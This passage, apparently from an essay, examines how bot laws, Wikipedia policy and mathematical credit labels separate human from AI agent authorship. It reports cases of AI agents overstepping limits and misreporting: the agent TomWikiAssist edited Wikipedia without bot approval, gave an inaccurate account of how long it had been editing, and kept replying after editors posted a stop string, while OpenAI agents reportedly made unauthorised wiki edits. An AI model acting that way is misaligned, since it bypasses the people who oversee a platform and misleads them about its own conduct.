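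The objection doesn't apply to every decision. Boddy and Joseph also suggest that insurers could charge more for agents with more agency, and a premium can rise smoothly with a score. Courts can likewise divide damages in proportion. Cut-offs are unavoidable mainly when the decision is whether to permit or forbid something.

Lewis instead defends a yes-or-no property called autoreflection. A system has it if and only if it can identify itself as operating in an environment, describe parts of its own design or limits, draw conclusions about its own state from these facts, and act on those conclusions and take in the response. The posting script lacks all four capacities, and Lewis argues that OpenClaw agents routinely have them. But people have them too, as Lewis says, so an operator posing as an agent would pass. The criteria can classify a system once we know that it wrote the text, so Lewis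 first needed the timing evidence to rule out people.

### Lines in law

California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17940*. Being "the result of a person" must require more than a person having set up the account, because otherwise no account would count as a bot. ABTL (2019), a publication for trial lawyers, noted that the meanings of "substantially all" and "the result of a person" were still open, and raised the case of a semi-automated customer-service account.

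Whether a hand relay is a bot under California's statute depends partly on the word "result", because the operator does the posting but the model produces the wording. Even if a court considered only the wording, the account would also have to be automated, and an account whose operator pastes in every post by hand isn't automated in any ordinary sense. So a hand relay is probably not a bot, even if a model wrote everything on it. A posting script is automated, but its owner could argue that the posts are the result of the person who typed them. An agent loop fits the definition best, but the statute counts corporations as persons, so a company could argue that posts by an agent following its marketing plan are the result of a person.

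This problem matters less because the law has a narrow purpose. It forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, and an operator who discloses the bot isn't liable. It doesn't cover people who pose as AI agents on Moltbook.

A 2025 bill would have changed the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) describes a version that added automated accounts whose posts "are the result of generative artificial intelligence". Under that wording, nobody could have defended an agent loop by pointing to the person behind it. A later version, in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), included what "a reasonable person could believe is a human being". According to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025), the Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2 in June 2025, but a Senate committee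 held it back that August. The original definition is still in the code.

A law on customer-service chatbots that the governor signed on September 28, 2026 also uses the idea of a reasonable person (text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609*, 2026). Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present such a chatbot as a human, and they must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The test is therefore the customer's impression rather than the source of the words, and that impression is much easier to establish than what happened inside the company. The test is harder to apply when an employee reads a chatbot's answers aloud over the telephone. The customer is right to think a human is on the line but wrong about who is composing the answers, and it isn't clear that the customer is "interacting with" the chatbot at all.

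The European Union's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes AI systems from other software partly by their ability to infer from input how to produce outputs. Recital 12, which explains the definition, excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The posting script is therefore outside the Act, and the language model is inside it whether a program or a person posts its output. The word "solely" makes the script's status less clear if the operator had a model write it. The code might be identical to what the operator would have typed, but people alone didn't define its rules. The sensible answer is that the script remains outside the Act because it still infers nothing. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 rule out an exhaustive list of what counts as an AI system, and the amendments it proposed that November did not change the definition.

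Another part of the Act is more relevant to the question about approval. Anyone who uses AI to produce text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is artificial, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An operator could therefore publish a relayed article without a label only if they had read it and took editorial responsibility for it.

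### Wikipedia and the agent Tom

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia and creating articles, mostly about AI safety and forecasting. On March 6, volunteers flagged its writing as AI-generated. The account then identified itself as an agent running on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. An administrator, Chaotic Enby, blocked it for running as an unapproved bot.

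Chaotic Enby later asked whether the operator, Bryan, had told the agent to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to itself. According to *The Interrogation* (2026), a post on its own blog, TomWikiAssist replied that Bryan had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles, and that Bryan hadn't reviewed the edits before they went live. If this is true, the edits resemble the work of Account 7 or 8. However, the agent isn't a reliable witness. It claimed to have been editing for weeks before the block, but The Wikipedian dates the account's first edits to the week of the block.

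Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) reports that the operator, Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of a financial firm, said important material was missing from Wikipedia and he thought the agent could add it. He also said that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience. Gizmodo concluded that the bot was performing personhood at its owner's behest. That goes too far, because a suggestion to write about the block would supply the topic of the blog posts and perhaps start the run, but not supply the complaints in them. It also doesn't show who chose the Wikipedia articles.

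Jacobs may also have intervened by changing the agent's code. Editors twice posted a string of characters meant to make Claude stop responding. The agent fell silent the first time but not the second. One editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. So the agent may have written its own replies to the editors but depended on a person to keep it able to reply.

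As worded in May 2024, Wikipedia's bot policy treats a program as a bot if it needs no further human decisions after its launch, and as assisted editing if it leaves each decision to the user. By that definition, both a posting script and an agent loop are bots. A small group of experienced editors decides unclear cases. An application for approval must state precisely what the bot will do, which is difficult for an agent that picks its own subjects. Unsupervised bots normally may not even correct spelling, because that depends on context, so it is hard to see how one that writes whole articles could win approval.

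Under the policy, it doesn't matter whether a bot, a person with a script or an unaided person made rapid or large-scale edits if those edits go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person would have avoided. When others wondered whether Tom was a person playing a prank, one editor likewise said it made no meaningful difference to how to proceed.

Wikipedia's editors then added a different line on March 20, 2026, when they banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, except to suggest improvements to an editor's own writing or to help with translation. The earlier rule had covered only new articles written from scratch. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, said it was a response to both people and agents using models to create content, as Adair reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). A person who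 pastes a chatbot's paragraph into an article now breaks the same rule as an agent, so editors no longer need to find out who pasted it. They do need to recognise a model's writing, which may be no easier. The new rule hasn't kept agents away. In October, Wikimedia, the foundation that hosts Wikipedia, said that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits to its wikis, according to Muncaster's *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (2026).

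### Labels for mathematical results

Mathematicians have had to describe AI's share in a result more finely, because a proof can be valuable whoever found it. In February 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a two-part label in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*. A letter shows whether the work was mainly human, a collaboration or essentially autonomous, and a number from 0 to 4 shows how significant the result is. Separate ratings keep a trivial result that a model found alone from sounding more impressive than a major one it found with help. The researchers also proposed publishing each result with a card that records the important exchanges between the people and the model.

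The word "essentially" allows borderline cases. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described an AI solution to a problem posed by Paul Erdős as more or less autonomous, although it came after feedback on a first attempt. "There is a mistake somewhere" and "the mistake is in line 12, try induction" are both feedback, but the second could contain the main idea. Readers could see this difference on a card with the actual messages, but not from a single letter.

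Another reason the minimum spanning tree algorithm would be hard to label is that its discovery looks autonomous, but the finished paper looks like a collaboration. Separate labels for finding a proof, checking it and writing it up would avoid the problem. Even then, "autonomous" discovery usually means that the model worked independently on a problem that a person chose and asked it to solve.

A result's label may also need correcting later. Tao's public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems accounts for whether readers have found an earlier solution in the literature. Finding one makes the result less novel, but it doesn't change how much help the model had unless the model had also seen that solution.

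### A line for each purpose

Researchers who study models can draw a strict line because they are free to leave out doubtful accounts. Suppose 600 of 1,000 accounts are agents. A loose rule might keep 700 accounts, 560 of them agents, so 20% of the sample would not be agents. A strict rule that kept 200 accounts, 190 of them agents, would cut this to 5%. The strict rule gives a better sample if those 190 behave like the agents it left out, but a worse one if they are unusually regular or talkative.

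Where to draw the line also depends on the study. Account 4's posts are good evidence for research on how a model writes, even though a person pasted in every one, because that person didn't select or edit any of them. Account 3 is less useful, since its operator may have held back some drafts. Only Accounts 7 and 8 are suitable for research on what agents do when left alone.

Anyone assigning blame has to judge the doubtful cases too, but has less need for a line through the series of cases, because an operator who publishes unread text is just as careless when a timer sends it. A court may still need a cut-off for whether the operator took reasonable care, but that cut-off separates careful operators from careless ones and can fall anywhere in the series.

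A site that admits or blocks accounts needs a rule that its moderators can apply with the evidence they have. Wikipedia can act on bad edits without knowing whether a person or a program made them. Moltbook has a harder task because it is meant for agents, not people, and a person's post may be no worse than an agent's. It could ask operators to declare how each account works, including who writes the posts and whether anyone approves them. Some would lie, but the site would then have a clear reason to remove any account whose declaration was found to be false.

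For credit, the important line is between supplying an idea and working on it in other ways, such as checking or explaining it. It doesn't matter whether a timer triggered the post or a person pasted in the text. Copyright's test is a poor substitute because copyright protects expression, not ideas. A paper whose main idea came from a model can still reasonably list as authors only the people who take responsibility for it, provided it says plainly where the idea came from.
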